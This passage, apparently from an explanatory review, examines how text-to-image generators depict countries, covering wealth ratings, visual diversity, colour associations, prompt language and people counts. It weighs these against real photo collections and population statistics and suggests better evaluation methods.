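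### Signs of wealth

Gemini also rated each image from 1 to 5 on two scales. Affluence describes the wealth of the whole scene, from impoverished to luxurious, and maintenance describes the condition of the main object. An image can score high on one scale and low on the other. A Nigerian clay pot on muddy ground got 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance, while an Egyptian sports car got 5 for affluence but 2 for maintenance because its bonnet was dusty.

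Images for India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, averaging 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. Images for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked richest, averaging 3.53 and 4.30. We should expect some gap because these countries do differ in wealth. Judging whether the 1.2-point gap in affluence is too large would require rating a representative sample of real scenes from each country on the same scale, and *GeoDiv* has no such sample.

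The choice of generator made an even larger difference. These are the average ratings for houses in Nigeria:

| Generator | Affluence | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.18 | 3.81 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.15 | 4.99 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew run-down rural houses, while FLUX.1 drew large, spotless ones. FLUX.1 gave Nigeria, India, Britain and the United States much the same multi-storey house with a lawn and a porch. Its images of Nigeria avoid portraying the country as poor, but they show a wealthy Western suburb instead. Because the two models differ so much, an average over the four generators does not accurately describe the houses from either one.

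Basu and colleagues checked the model's ratings by asking three people in each of 14 countries to rate 40 images of their own country. The correlation between the model's ratings and the average human rating was 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance (1 would mean that both ranked the images in the same order). Agreement varied by country; for maintenance, the correlation was 0.86 in Mexico but only 0.37 in the United Kingdom.

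The correlations are weaker support for the wealth gap than they appear, because they test whether the model puts images of one country in the right order. If the model rated every Colombian image a point too low, the order and the correlation would stay the same, but the gap between Colombia and Japan would be a point too wide. The researchers also found no raters in Nigeria, one of the three countries at the bottom. The contrast in the Nigerian houses is too large for rating errors to explain easily, but the exact size of the gap between countries is uncertain.

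### Comparing the images with photographs

To check their scores, Basu and colleagues asked the same questions about real photographs from the GeoDE dataset. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) built GeoDE by paying more than 4,500 people to photograph everyday objects around them, because pictures from the web tend to show exciting and unusual things. The dataset contains 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions, and each photograph cost $1.08.

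The GeoDE photographs were more varied than the generated images. Their diversity score was 0.60 for the objects themselves, compared with 0.44 for the generators, and 0.42 for backgrounds, compared with 0.31. The condition of the objects also varied much more (0.61, compared with an average of 0.34), as one would expect of objects in everyday use, such as stoves. Affluence varied only slightly more in the photographs than in the generated images.

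More varied images are not always more realistic. For cars in Indonesia, the real photographs in GeoDE scored 0.49 for variety and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.85. The photographs mostly show ordinary mid-range cars on city streets, while the generator produced a range of old, rustic and decaying vehicles with an average affluence of 1.9.

Where the objects appear is also revealing. The table gives the share of images set indoors, over all the countries:

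| Object | GeoDE photographs | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 96% | 4% | 13% | 35% |
| Chair | 88% | 1% | 12% | 84% |
| Cooking pot | 96% | 1% | 11% | 57% |
| Stove | 93% | 16% | 58% | 88% |

People mostly photographed their cooking pots at home, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 put nearly all of its pots outdoors. One likely reason is that a pot on a kitchen counter doesn't look distinctly Nigerian, so the generator adds scenery that does. Basu and colleagues also had Gemini rate how strongly each image, including its background, reflected local culture, again from 1 to 5. On images of six countries, the three generators they report averaged between 2.66 and 3.28, and GeoDE's real photographs averaged 1.87. Like the recognition scores for DALLE STREET, these ratings suggest that generated images carry stronger national markers than real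 photographs do, although Gemini's ratings agreed only moderately with those of local people, and GeoDE has no photographs from India, one of the six countries.

The reliability of these comparisons depends on how people took the photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked contributors to photograph a single, well-lit object that filled at least a quarter of the frame, and to avoid capturing people. The photographs are therefore good evidence of what ordinary stoves, bags and houses look like, but not of streets and crowds, which the instructions pushed to the edge of the picture or out of it. The contributors were also not a random sample of the population. They had signed up for paid tasks with a data company and had its phone app, so the share of Nigerian houses in GeoDE with a tin roof can't be taken as the share in Nigeria.

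GeoDE also has no photographs from the United States and very few from some other countries, including only 12 of houses in China and 20 each in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Small samples tend to miss rare answers, which lowers the diversity score, so these gaps probably don't explain GeoDE's lead. But 20 photographs are too few to establish what Egyptian houses are made of. Nigeria has better coverage, with 203 photographs of cars. Basu and colleagues compared the diversity of the two collections rather than the share of each answer, so it would be useful to count the dirt roads in those 203 photographs.

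### When the choice of photographs changes the result

In *DIG In*, Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) compared five generators with real photographs from each world region and showed that the results can depend heavily on which collection of photographs is used. They converted every image into a list of numbers and drew a sphere around each real photograph, just large enough to reach a set number of its nearest real neighbours. Precision, used as a measure of realism, is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. Coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated image. A generator that always draws the same realistic Nigerian car would have high precision and low coverage.

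With GeoDE as the reference, both measures tended to be lower for Africa and West Asia than for Europe when the prompt named a region. Prompts for a car in Africa produced almost only boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like settings, which are rare in the real photographs. Naming a country instead of the region produced more sedans and infrastructure, although rural scenes still dominated. For some objects, naming a place nearly removed the object from the image. The images that matched the word "bag" least well often showed the country's flag.

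Hall and colleagues repeated the comparison with Dollar Street, which focuses on poor and remote places. Adding "in Africa" to the prompt had made most generators' images less like the real photographs in GeoDE, but it made images more like those in Dollar Street. The two comparisons covered different objects and used separate batches of generated images, but Hall and colleagues think the difference between the photo collections may explain the reversal. Stereotyped pictures of rural poverty would look inaccurate beside the belongings of people with a phone and paid online work, and fairly accurate beside photographs chosen to show poor households. Neither collection represents the whole population, so neither result alone shows how accurately the generators depict Africa.

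These measures rate the whole picture, so they don't show whether a problem lies in the car or the road. A follow-up, *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024), scored objects and backgrounds separately for one widely used generator. The differences between regions tended to be larger in the backgrounds, but the generator also struggled to produce modern vehicles for Africa.

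### Newer generators were less varied

Such problems can be worse in newer generators. In *GeoDiv*, the average diversity score fell from 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.37 for version 3 and 0.35 for version 3.5. FLUX.1, also newer than version 2.1, had the lowest score, 0.32. Hall and colleagues had also found earlier that Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to do worse than version 1.5 on both precision and coverage. They suspected that extra training on attractive pictures had moved the newer version away from ordinary ones.

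Some of the older models' variety may be error. Basu and colleagues noticed that some of Stable Diffusion 2.1's stoves were too distorted to have a recognisable cooktop, and such distortions can raise the score. FLUX.1 scored low because nearly everything it drew was in perfect condition, which gave it a maintenance diversity of only 0.15. Its objects and backgrounds were slightly more varied than those of Stable Diffusion 3.5. All four models are open, and commercial systems that rewrite prompts may behave differently.

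### One name for a varied country

A country prompt also has to stand for many different places. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026), in *AI's Blind Spots*, tested this with the United States. They asked FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for street-view photos of every state, every state capital and simply "USA", with 150 images per name. They converted the images into lists of numbers and compared each pair of places with the Fréchet distance,

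$$d=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of a place's images and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary around it. The distance is zero when two sets have the same average and the same variation.

Both generators produced distinct images for different states. FLUX.1-schnell's images of Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah, for example, formed a desert group. Little of this range appeared when the prompt was only "USA". FLUX.1-schnell's USA images were closest to its images of New Jersey (a distance of 332) and farthest from those of Hawaii (2,595). Stable Diffusion 3.5's were closest to Illinois (414) and farthest from Arizona (3,353). Beneduce and colleagues conclude that the national prompt reduces the country to a metropolitan stereotype.

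The narrowing is plausible, but the distances alone don't prove it, because Hawaii would be far from even a perfectly fair national average. A more direct test would pool the images of all 50 states and check whether the "USA" images vary less than the pool. "Metropolitan" is also a loose description. Jackson and Little Rock are among the capitals closest to FLUX.1-schnell's "USA", while California, the most populous state, ranks 46th of 50. And since most Americans live in urban areas, a mostly urban picture fairly represents where people live, though not the country's land.

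The generators drew some small US state capitals as other places, probably because they used a more famous meaning of the name. FLUX.1-schnell gave Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European architecture, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave Olympia, in Washington State, buildings like those of ancient Greece.

*GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) compared generated images with real photographs of 112 named stretches of street in 25 cities, each with at least 25 Mapillary photographs. Six open generators drew each street from a prompt giving its name, neighbourhood and city. Software then ranked up to five sets of real photographs by their similarity to each generated image: the correct street, two others in the same city and two in other cities. It ranked the correct street first for 40% of the generated images, compared with 86% for real photographs that Tan had held back for the test.

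Most of that 40% came from getting the city right. On a scale where 1 means identical, the generated images had an average similarity of 0.45 to the correct street, 0.45 and 0.43 to the two other streets in the same city, and about 0.15 to streets elsewhere. When Tan replaced both the street and the neighbourhood in the prompt with wrong ones, the software still matched 34% of the images to the original street. The generators had learned a recognisable look for each city, which changed little with the street named in the prompt.

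## Which colours are tied to which countries

Software can measure the colours that a generator gives to a place without recognising objects. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the average colours of the DALLE STREET images for 67 countries. The images of Greece were bluer than the rest, and those of the Netherlands were redder or more orange. Averaging is simple, but it discards most of what people notice about colour, and nobody appears to have checked the results against real photographs of the same countries.

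### From pixels to a country's average colour

A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for the strength of red, green and blue. Pure blue is (0, 0, 255), pure yellow is (255, 255, 0), and three equal numbers give a shade of grey. Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the pixels within each image to get a single colour per image. They then averaged these colours for each country and for the whole collection, and measured how far each country's average was from the overall average.

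In symbols, an image $i$ with $P$ pixels has the average colour $m_i$. For a country $c$ with $n_c$ of the $N$ images, the difference from the overall average is $\Delta_c$:

$$m_i=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}(R_p,G_p,B_p),\qquad \Delta_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}m_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i$$

Here is the calculation for two countries, with invented numbers:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
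| Average of all images | 130 | 118 | 104 |
| Average for country A | 120 | 120 | 140 |
| Difference for A | −10 | +2 | +36 |
| Average for country B | 150 | 112 | 90 |
| Difference for B | +20 | −6 | −14 |

The average colour of Country A's images is shifted towards blue. Country B's is shifted towards orange, with more red and less blue than usual. Both averages are dull, a bluish grey for A and a brown for B, as averages over this many pixels nearly always are. A "blue" country in this analysis is therefore one whose images are bluer than those of other countries.

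The result also depends on which other countries are in the collection. About 27% of the DALLE STREET images depict African countries. If the collection had included more Mediterranean countries instead, Greece might have stood out less.

Mukherjee and colleagues highlight Greece for blue and the Netherlands for red or orange, while a chart in their appendix highlights Burkina Faso for red. They suggest the likely cause is recurring scenery, with blue seas in the Greek images and fields of red tulips in the Dutch ones.

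The Greek explanation is plausible, since the annotators' notes for Greece list "blue and white", the sea and olives. Their notes for the Netherlands list windmills, cheese and Dutch clothing, but not tulips. Several of the ten categories are indoor or close-up scenes, such as kitchens, wardrobes and plates of food, where a tulip field could appear only through a window or in a painting. Brick walls and orange decorations would shift the average colour in the same direction as tulips would.

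The researchers had the data to test this in two ways, but the study reports neither. GPT-4V had listed the objects in each image with their colours, so the researchers could have counted the red tulips and checked whether the Dutch images without them were still redder than average. They could also have compared categories, because if Greek wardrobes are as blue as Greek homes, the sea is probably not the main reason for the blue.

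### What the average hides

An image that is half pure blue and half pure yellow averages to (127.5, 127.5, 127.5), a medium grey. Averaging would therefore make a picture filled with Ukrainian flags almost colourless. Likewise, if half of a country's pictures are blue and half are yellow, the country's average is grey even though none of the pictures is.

The average also doesn't show whether a colour shift comes from a small patch of strong colour or a faint tint over a large area. If the overall red average is again the invented 130, tulips with a red value of 230 covering a tenth of the picture raise its red average by 10 points, and so does brownish earth with a red value of 150 covering half of it. A Dutch flower field and a dry village in Burkina Faso could thus have the same red shift.

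Brightness also affects the colour values. If a country's images are lighter than average, with differences of (+15, +15, +15), the country is above average on red, green and blue, so a high red value means little unless the green and blue values are lower. Lighting can also change the balance between the three, because a white wall at sunset has orange pixels. If a generator drew Greek scenes at noon and Dutch scenes at dusk, their colours would differ even if every object in them were identical.

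Mukherjee and colleagues counted a country as notable if its average red, green or blue value was more than one standard deviation from the mean, the same lenient threshold they used for the artifact scores. If the 67 country averages roughly follow a bell curve, about 21 countries will fall outside that range for each colour. If the three colours varied independently, about 46 countries would fall outside it for at least one. In practice the number would be lower, because lighter images raise all three values together. Some countries will always fall outside the range, even if random variation between images is the only source of difference.

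A confidence interval would be more informative. If the average blue value of individual images for a country has a standard deviation of 30 points, then with 148 images the uncertainty in the country's average is about $1.96\times 30/\sqrt{148}\approx 4.8$ points either way. Chance could then explain a shift of 4 points but not one of 36. The analysis would also need a stricter threshold than the usual 5%, because 67 countries and three colours make 201 comparisons, and around 10 of them would pass by chance. The Greek and Dutch shifts may well pass such a test, but the study does not report one.

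### Better ways to measure colour

The simplest improvement is a histogram, which counts how many pixels fall into each range of colour. The blue and yellow image would then produce two tall bars instead of an average grey. Researchers can also extract a palette. *Decoding Tourist Perception in Historic Urban Quarters with Multimodal Social Media Data* (2025), a study of tourist photographs of Shanghai, grouped each photograph's pixels into five clusters of similar colour. It also separately sorted the pixels into 1,000 predefined hues from a Chinese colour system and kept the 20 most frequent. Clustering can merge colours that a viewer would keep apart, and sorting can count two nearly identical shades as different hues.

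Red, green and blue values are also a poor guide to how different two colours look to a person. The L\*a\*b\* colour space was designed so that equal distances between colours look roughly equal. It has one number for lightness, one for the range from green to red and one for the range from blue to yellow. *Text-to-image models reveal specific color-emotion associations* (Alvarado) measured the L\*a\*b\* values and chroma, or colour intensity, of images generated for different emotions. Red and chroma had a joint effect in images of joy and rage. A similar analysis by country could distinguish a vivid red from a brownish one, which would help to separate the Netherlands from Burkina Faso.

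Results should also be reported separately for each category, because DALLE STREET's average colour for a country blends wall paint, food, fabric and sky. In Shanghai, quarters with enclosed spaces, such as food streets, tended to have warmer colours. If a generator sets more scenes outdoors for one country than for another, their average colours may differ even if the kitchens and front doors are painted alike. DALLE STREET has so few images per category and country that it could reveal only large differences between countries within a category.

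### Red chairs, bags and shopfronts for China

Basu and colleagues avoided the blending problem because their questions for the vision-language model included the main colour of the object itself. They found what they call an apparent correlation between China and red, in these combinations:

| Object | Generators with a bias towards red for China |
|---|---|
| Bag | Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1-dev |
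| Chair | Stable Diffusion 3 |
| Shopfront | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev |

FLUX.1 usually drew brown leather bags, but its bags for China tended to be red, even though the prompt did not include a request for anything typical of China.

The link between red and China seems to be limited to particular objects and generators. Basu and colleagues do not mention red cars, cooking pots or stoves for China, although red was a possible answer for all three, but their list of examples may not be complete. This may be why China is not one of the red countries that Mukherjee and colleagues highlight. A red chair fills a small part of the picture, so averaging colour over the whole image dilutes it. The two studies also used different generators, and DALL·E 3 may draw less red for China.

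Some colours were common regardless of country. The generators nearly always made plates white, and both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 tended to make chairs brown. A brown chair in a picture of Nigeria is therefore weak evidence of a link between brown and Nigeria.

The fixed answer lists also limit the colour results. The list for bags had eleven colours, but the list for houses had only white, yellow, brown, beige and grey. A blue, pink or green house could fit only "none of the above", and Basu and colleagues kept such answers in the results only if they made up more than 30% of the images for a question. If a fifth of the houses generated for one country were blue, the house-colour results would not show it.

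It is harder to establish whether the red objects are stereotypes. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) lists 22 visual attributes that the stereotype collection SeeGULL records for Chinese people, including "red". This is some evidence that people associate the colour with China, but the entry describes people and may refer to politics, so it doesn't show that anyone expects Chinese chairs to be red.

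The real share of red objects is also unknown. Red is a festive colour in China and common on shop signs, so an accurate generator might draw more red shopfronts there than in Spain. Basu and colleagues asked the same colour questions about the crowdsourced GeoDE collection's photographs from China (66 of chairs, 73 of bags and 40 of shopfronts), but they did not publish the share of each colour. Forty shopfronts would give only a rough figure. If 12 of them were red, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. A sample of that size would still be enough to detect a generator that made nearly all shopfronts red.

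### The language of the prompt also changes the colours

All the colour results so far come from English prompts. Holtermann and colleagues studied how the images change when the same request is made in different languages. They wrote prompts such as "a photo of a German person" for 171 national and cultural identities, had native speakers translate them into 13 other languages, and gave them to seven openly available generators. Every image started from the same seed, so different starting noise cannot explain the differences between languages.

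The researchers took the eight most prominent colour clusters across the images for each language and measured their brightness. Prompts in European languages tended to produce darker images than prompts in Chinese or Hindi. They also compared palettes for one identity, "German", across all the languages, and for 20 random identities in German and in Chinese. They think the analysis suggests that even an image's style can vary with the prompt's language.

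The size of the effect is uncertain because the study presents it in charts, without average differences or a statistical test. Its measure of brightness is also unusual. It uses the "value" in the HSV colour system, which depends only on the strongest of a pixel's three numbers:

$$V=\frac{\max(R,G,B)}{255}$$

White and pure blue both have a value of 1, although blue looks much darker. Images with a high value may therefore be more colourful rather than lighter. The L\*a\*b\* system would separate lightness from colourfulness.

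The brighter images are also not good evidence that the generators associate China or India with bright colours. The brightness charts cover Kandinsky 2.1, Kandinsky 3 and FLUX.1, none of which officially supports Chinese or Hindi. When a generator can't interpret a prompt, it may produce an unrelated image. For several languages, including Chinese and Hindi, more than 30% of the descriptions of Kandinsky 3's images contained words such as "butterflies", "fantastical" and "dreamlike". Bright fantasy scenes could explain the result.

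If a researcher asks for Greek houses in Greek and Dutch houses in Dutch, a difference in colour could come from the country, the language or both. The studies of DALLE STREET and everyday objects avoided this problem by using only English prompts, but their results may not apply to people who write prompts in Greek.

### No census of colour

No statistical office records how common a colour is across a whole country, such as blue in Greece, but a few record the colours of single kinds of object. Britain's vehicle register, for example, includes the colour of each car and could serve as a baseline for generated images of British cars. For kitchens, streets and clothes, the nearest available baseline is a set of real photographs that match the generated images in subject, framing and setting.

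No published study appears to have made this comparison for colour, country by country. Mukherjee and colleagues were in a good position to do so because they also used 4,137 Dollar Street photographs in the same ten categories. These include photographs from the Netherlands and Burkina Faso but none from Greece, the country with the study's clearest colour result. Some other countries have few photographs, such as Papua New Guinea, with only 14 across all ten categories.

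*Where Do Images Come From?* comes closest to comparing colours by country. It compared generated images with real photographs by object and country, but measured general visual similarity, which doesn't isolate colour. On average, the real photographs scored 2.7 times as high for diversity. The generated images looked realistic but covered only part of the real range. A comparison of colours should therefore include their spread as well as their average. If real front doors in a country are red, green, white and blue, and the generated ones are all greyish brown, the two averages could still be almost the same.

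As with the pictures of Africa, the result can depend on which photographs are used for comparison. In Shanghai, building fronts contained more green and blue in social media photographs, and more orange and yellow in street-view images of the same quarters. *Decoding Tourist Perception in Historic Urban Quarters with Multimodal Social Media Data* attributes this to people selecting and editing pictures to suit the platform. A generator trained on similar web pictures might match social media closely but still be bluer than the street. The blue in generated pictures of Greece would probably look normal next to holiday photographs, but might look exaggerated next to photographs of suburban Athens.

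Generators also have colour tendencies unrelated to country. *CoDA* (2026), a study of how to detect generated images, examined more than 60,000 images per generator. The generated images often had more muted palettes than real photographs, or a few dominant hues. The difference remained when the researchers generated images to match the content and composition of real ones. TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* describes a slight yellow tint across ChatGPT's images, judged by eye. If a researcher compared tinted images of one country with real photographs, the tint would appear specific to that country.

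One solution is to compare differences. The researcher first measures how far the generated images for a country lie from the average of all generated images, then subtracts the same difference for real photographs:

$$E_c=(\text{generated}_c-\text{generated}_{\text{all}})-(\text{real}_c-\text{real}_{\text{all}})$$

Suppose the generated images of country A are 36 points bluer than the average for all generated images, and real photographs of A are 20 points bluer than the average for all real photographs. The generator then exaggerates A's blueness by 16 points. This subtraction cancels out a yellow tint that affects every country equally, but not a tendency to mute bright colours, which affects some scenes more than others. A country with brightly painted houses would lose more colour than one with grey houses, so the researcher would still need to compare the full histograms for each kind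 of scene.

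## How many people appear, and which population figure to compare

Official statistics cover population for every country, but not colour. However, total population, density and household size are different measures, and a generator's images can match one but not another. Mukherjee and colleagues faced this problem when they noticed that DALL·E 3 drew more people for some countries than for others from identical prompts. They counted the people in the DALLE STREET images and found that pictures of African countries tended to be crowded and pictures of European countries sparse.

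### From a list of objects to a head count

The people counts come from the same GPT-4V lists as the artifacts. GPT-4V gave exact numbers below ten and "more than 10" otherwise. Mukherjee and colleagues merged related words such as "people", "person", "man" and "woman", sorted the images into three buckets by number of people, and compared the buckets country by country.

The merging can make the count too high or too low. Suppose a list contains eight people and, as a separate entry, three women in headscarves. The women may already be among the eight, but adding them gives 11 and moves the picture up a bucket. If the software did not recognise "vendor" or "grandmother" as a person, a busy market stall could be counted as having no people. The researchers give four of the merged words as examples but do not explain how they handled overlaps.

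The edges of the buckets also differ between the main text (less than 5, 5 to 10, more than 10) and the appendix (1–5, 5–10, more than 10). Most pictures land in the same place either way, but some do not:

| People in the picture | Bucket in the main text | Bucket in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | less than 5 | none |
| 3 | less than 5 | 1–5 |
| 5 | 5 to 10 | 1–5 or 5–10 |
| 10 | 5 to 10, although GPT-4V would write "more than 10" | 5–10, with the same problem |

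Empty pictures matter most, because front doors, wardrobes and plates of food can be shown without people. The main text's definition groups an empty kitchen with a kitchen containing a family of four. A low count for a European country could therefore mean small groups of people or rooms with nobody in them.

Most images fell into the lowest or highest bucket, and few fell in between. The mix of subjects probably explains part of this, since an image of a wardrobe may show nobody, while an image of a social drink may show a party. GPT-4V may also have written "more than 10" for groups too blurred to count, even if they contained only eight people.

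The difference between Africa and Europe is a general tendency, but the exact order of the countries is much less certain. Each country has about 148 images, so if 30% of them show more than ten people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 38%. Many countries could swap places within that range. Results for single categories, with about 15 images each, are even less certain.

Three annotators each checked 100 samples, answering true or false to whether GPT-4V's bucket for the number of people was approximately correct. They mostly agreed with GPT-4V, though Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how often. The test was fairly easy to pass because few pictures were near the edge of a bucket, and annotators who saw a proposed answer had less reason to count for themselves. But a broad contrast between continents needs only roughly correct counts, so the check makes it unlikely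 that GPT-4V's mistakes produced the whole pattern, unless most of them were on pictures from one continent.

### What the study claims about real populations

In the main text, Mukherjee and colleagues write that the counts often misrepresent actual population densities. In the appendix, they say more cautiously that the order of the countries looked "slightly different" from population statistics and that they therefore drew no correlations. Taken literally, "slightly different" could describe a fairly good match. They published no correlation coefficient and did not specify which statistics they consulted, so they observed a divergence but did not measure it.

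A coefficient would have meant little anyway without a reason for choosing one population figure over another. Density, the figure in the main text, is a country's midyear population divided by its land area, according to the World Bank's *Metadata Glossary*. Here are six of the 67 countries with three possible baselines, and each country's rank among the six in brackets:

| Country | Population (millions) | People per km² | Average household | Year of household figure |
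|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 180 (1) | 1,350 (1) | 4.5 (2) | 2014 |
| Burkina Faso | 24 (2) | 86 (4) | 5.9 (1) | 2014 |
| Netherlands | 18 (3) | 540 (3) | 2.2 (6) | 2011 |
| Rwanda | 14 (4) | 580 (2) | 4.3 (3=) | 2015 |
| Greece | 10 (5) | 78 (5) | 2.4 (5) | 2011 |
| Mongolia | 3.5 (6) | 2.2 (6) | 4.3 (3=) | 2000 |

The populations and densities are recent estimates, but the household figures are older. Average household size worldwide has fallen by about half a person per decade, so Mongolia's average may now be closer to three people. That would still be more than in Greece or the Netherlands.

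Suppose a generator draws more people for Burkina Faso, Rwanda and Mongolia than for the Netherlands. This pattern matches household size for all three countries, total population only for Burkina Faso, and density only for Rwanda, which is slightly denser than the Netherlands. The Netherlands is about 245 times as dense as Mongolia. A critic of the generator could therefore cite density and a defender could cite household size, both using official figures.

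The choice also matters for the study's main result. DALLE STREET happens to include 18 African and 18 European countries, and these are their medians:

| | African countries | European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 26 million | 11 million |
| People per km² | 100 | 92 |
| Average household | 4.6 | 2.4 |

The two groups have almost the same median density, so density gives little reason to expect more people in the African pictures. Household size gives a clear reason, because the smallest African average, South Africa's 3.4, is larger than the largest European one, the 2.9 of Romania and Serbia. (The household figures leave out Somalia and Tunisia.) The generated pictures differ in the direction that household size would predict, even if they misrepresent density.

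But household size doesn't explain the crowds. Even in Senegal, which has some of the largest households in the world, the average is about 8.4 people. In Burkina Faso, 46% of households have six or more members, compared with about 1% in the Netherlands. If DALL·E 3 had learned this difference and drawn whole households, many of its pictures of Burkina Faso would show between five and ten people, but for most countries almost no pictures fell in that range.

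### Which figure fits which picture

Total population is an unsuitable baseline for all ten categories because a picture shows one scene, not a whole country. India has about 240 times as many people as Denmark, but the number of people in a typical kitchen does not differ by that ratio.

Population density is more relevant to images of cars, front doors and the outsides of homes, where passers-by might appear. But national density includes deserts, mountains and farmland, where few people live. For example, a country with 10 million people and 100,000 km² of land has 100 people per km², whether they are spread evenly or all live in cities that cover 1,000 km². In the second case, the density in the cities is 10,000 per km², so a street outside a typical home would look very different. A better baseline is population-weighted density, which averages the density around each resident instead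 of around each piece of land. It would help with Egypt, where most people live along the Nile and most of the land is desert.

Household size fits family snapshots best and is a rough guide for kitchens and home interiors, but it doesn't match any of them perfectly. People often take family photographs when relatives are visiting, and the photographer is missing from the picture. On an ordinary afternoon, some of the household will be at work or school, so an accurate picture of the kitchen would usually show fewer people than live there.

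The prompt for family snapshots may also inflate the number of people counted. Because the template used the plural, "a typical scene of family snapshots", DALL·E 3 could reasonably draw a wall or table covered with photographs. GPT-4V was told to describe pictures on the wall, so it could have listed the people in them along with any real people in the scene. Four framed pictures of three people each would then add 12 people to the count, even if the room were empty.

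No population figure is appropriate for plates of food, drinking vessels, wall decorations and wardrobes, because most such pictures don't need anyone in them. If a picture of a plate of rice in Togo has eleven people in the background, the framing is wide, but the picture doesn't misrepresent Togo's population. The framing may still be skewed by country, but the only way to find out is to see how often people appear in real photographs of plates. For social drinks, the relevant figure would be the usual size of a group that drinks together, which a census does not record.

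Mukherjee and colleagues pooled all ten categories into one set of buckets per country. No single population figure can serve as a baseline for that mixture, so they were sensible not to publish a correlation.

### Possible reasons for the crowds

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the counts may reflect how the model represents societies, as collectivist (centred on the group) or individualist (centred on the individual), but they did not test this. One test would be to compare the counts with a survey measure of collectivism, country by country within each continent. Without such a test, any other difference between Africa and Europe could explain the pattern equally well.

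The setting of the images could also explain the higher counts. An outdoor scene has room for more people than a kitchen, so if DALL·E 3 set African meals and drinks outdoors more often, the counts would rise without any learned association with collectivism. The training photographs could have a similar effect if those captioned "Ghana" more often show markets or school visits, and those captioned "Sweden" more often show landscapes and interiors.

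The request for a typical, culturally accurate scene may also have added people. An easy way to make a picture of a plate look Togolese is to surround it with people in patterned cloth, while a flag can make one look Danish without adding anyone. Prompt revision is another possible cause, if it added words such as "a large family gathers".

The existing DALLE STREET data could help narrow down these explanations. GPT-4V's lists include background objects, so a researcher could separate indoor kitchens from outdoor ones and compare African and European countries within each group. If the gap disappeared, the setting would be the likely cause. If indoor African kitchens were still more crowded than indoor European ones, the setting could not be the whole explanation.

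### Quiet backgrounds in another study

In *GeoDiv*, Basu and colleagues found that most backgrounds were quiet and empty for every country and all four generators, even in pictures of cars and houses. This seems to conflict with the crowds described above.

Their vision-language model classified each outdoor background as crowded, moderately busy or quiet. These categories combine people with vehicles, so a street with a traffic jam and no pedestrians could count as crowded. A background with a few people still counts as quiet. The classification also leaves out indoor scenes, such as kitchens and living rooms, and people in the foreground, whom GPT-4V would have counted in DALLE STREET.

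The collections also differ in subject. Both include cars, houses and plates of food, but the other *GeoDiv* prompts were for things such as bags, chairs and stoves, and none was for a family or a social occasion. "A typical scene of social drink in Nigeria" almost requires an image of people together, which "A photo of a chair in Nigeria" does not.

Basu and colleagues tested three variants of their prompt on two generators and found that small changes of wording can shift the background. When they replaced "a photo of" with "an image of", FLUX.1 more often drew clean, organised kitchens around its stoves. When they replaced "in" with "located in", it placed more chairs on courtyard or tiled surfaces. FLUX.1's diversity scores for the "located in" version correlated at only 0.45 with those for the original prompt, compared with 0.80 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. If such minor edits change the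 surroundings, asking for a typical, culturally accurate scene could easily change the number of people. DALL·E 3 may also draw more people than the open generators, or its prompt revision may add them.

The two results may not conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues compared countries with each other, whereas Basu and colleagues described what most pictures had in common. If 30% of the pictures for Nigeria and 10% of those for Spain were crowded, Nigeria would rank far above Spain, but most pictures of both countries would still not be crowded. *GeoDiv* is also a limited check on the African pattern because Nigeria and Egypt are its only African countries. Basu and colleagues released the answers for every country, object and generator, so anyone could compare the share of crowded backgrounds for Nigeria and Egypt with the share for Britain, Italy and Spain.

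### How to settle the question

A better test would start by running the same counting instructions on real photographs. This would take little extra work because the study already used 820 Dollar Street photographs from Africa and 593 from Europe. These are too few to compare most individual countries, but enough to compare the continents, ideally one category at a time. Dollar Street's emphasis on poor and remote places could distort the result if poorer families are larger. GeoDE would be worse for this purpose because its contributors were told to keep people out of the picture.

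As with colour, the researcher would then compare the gap between continents in the generated images with the gap in real photographs. Suppose the share of pictures with more than ten people is 25 percentage points higher for Africa than for Europe in the generated images, but only 7 points higher in the real photographs. The generator then exaggerates the gap by 18 points. If the real gap is also about 25 points, the generator represents the difference between the continents accurately, regardless of their population densities.

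Measuring how much the wording matters would require new images. For each country, the researcher would use a plain prompt ("a kitchen in Rwanda") and the original template, with a default prompt ("a kitchen") for comparison. Recording the revised prompts would show whether the language model had added the people. The test would need about 290 images per country and wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% of pictures containing people. For kitchens in six countries, the two wordings that name a place would require 3,480 images, which would cost about $280 at the price Mukherjee and colleagues paid.

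The software should record exact numbers of people, including zero, and count people in the room separately from people in framed photographs. Annotators should count without seeing the software's count, and the researcher should report the errors for each continent.

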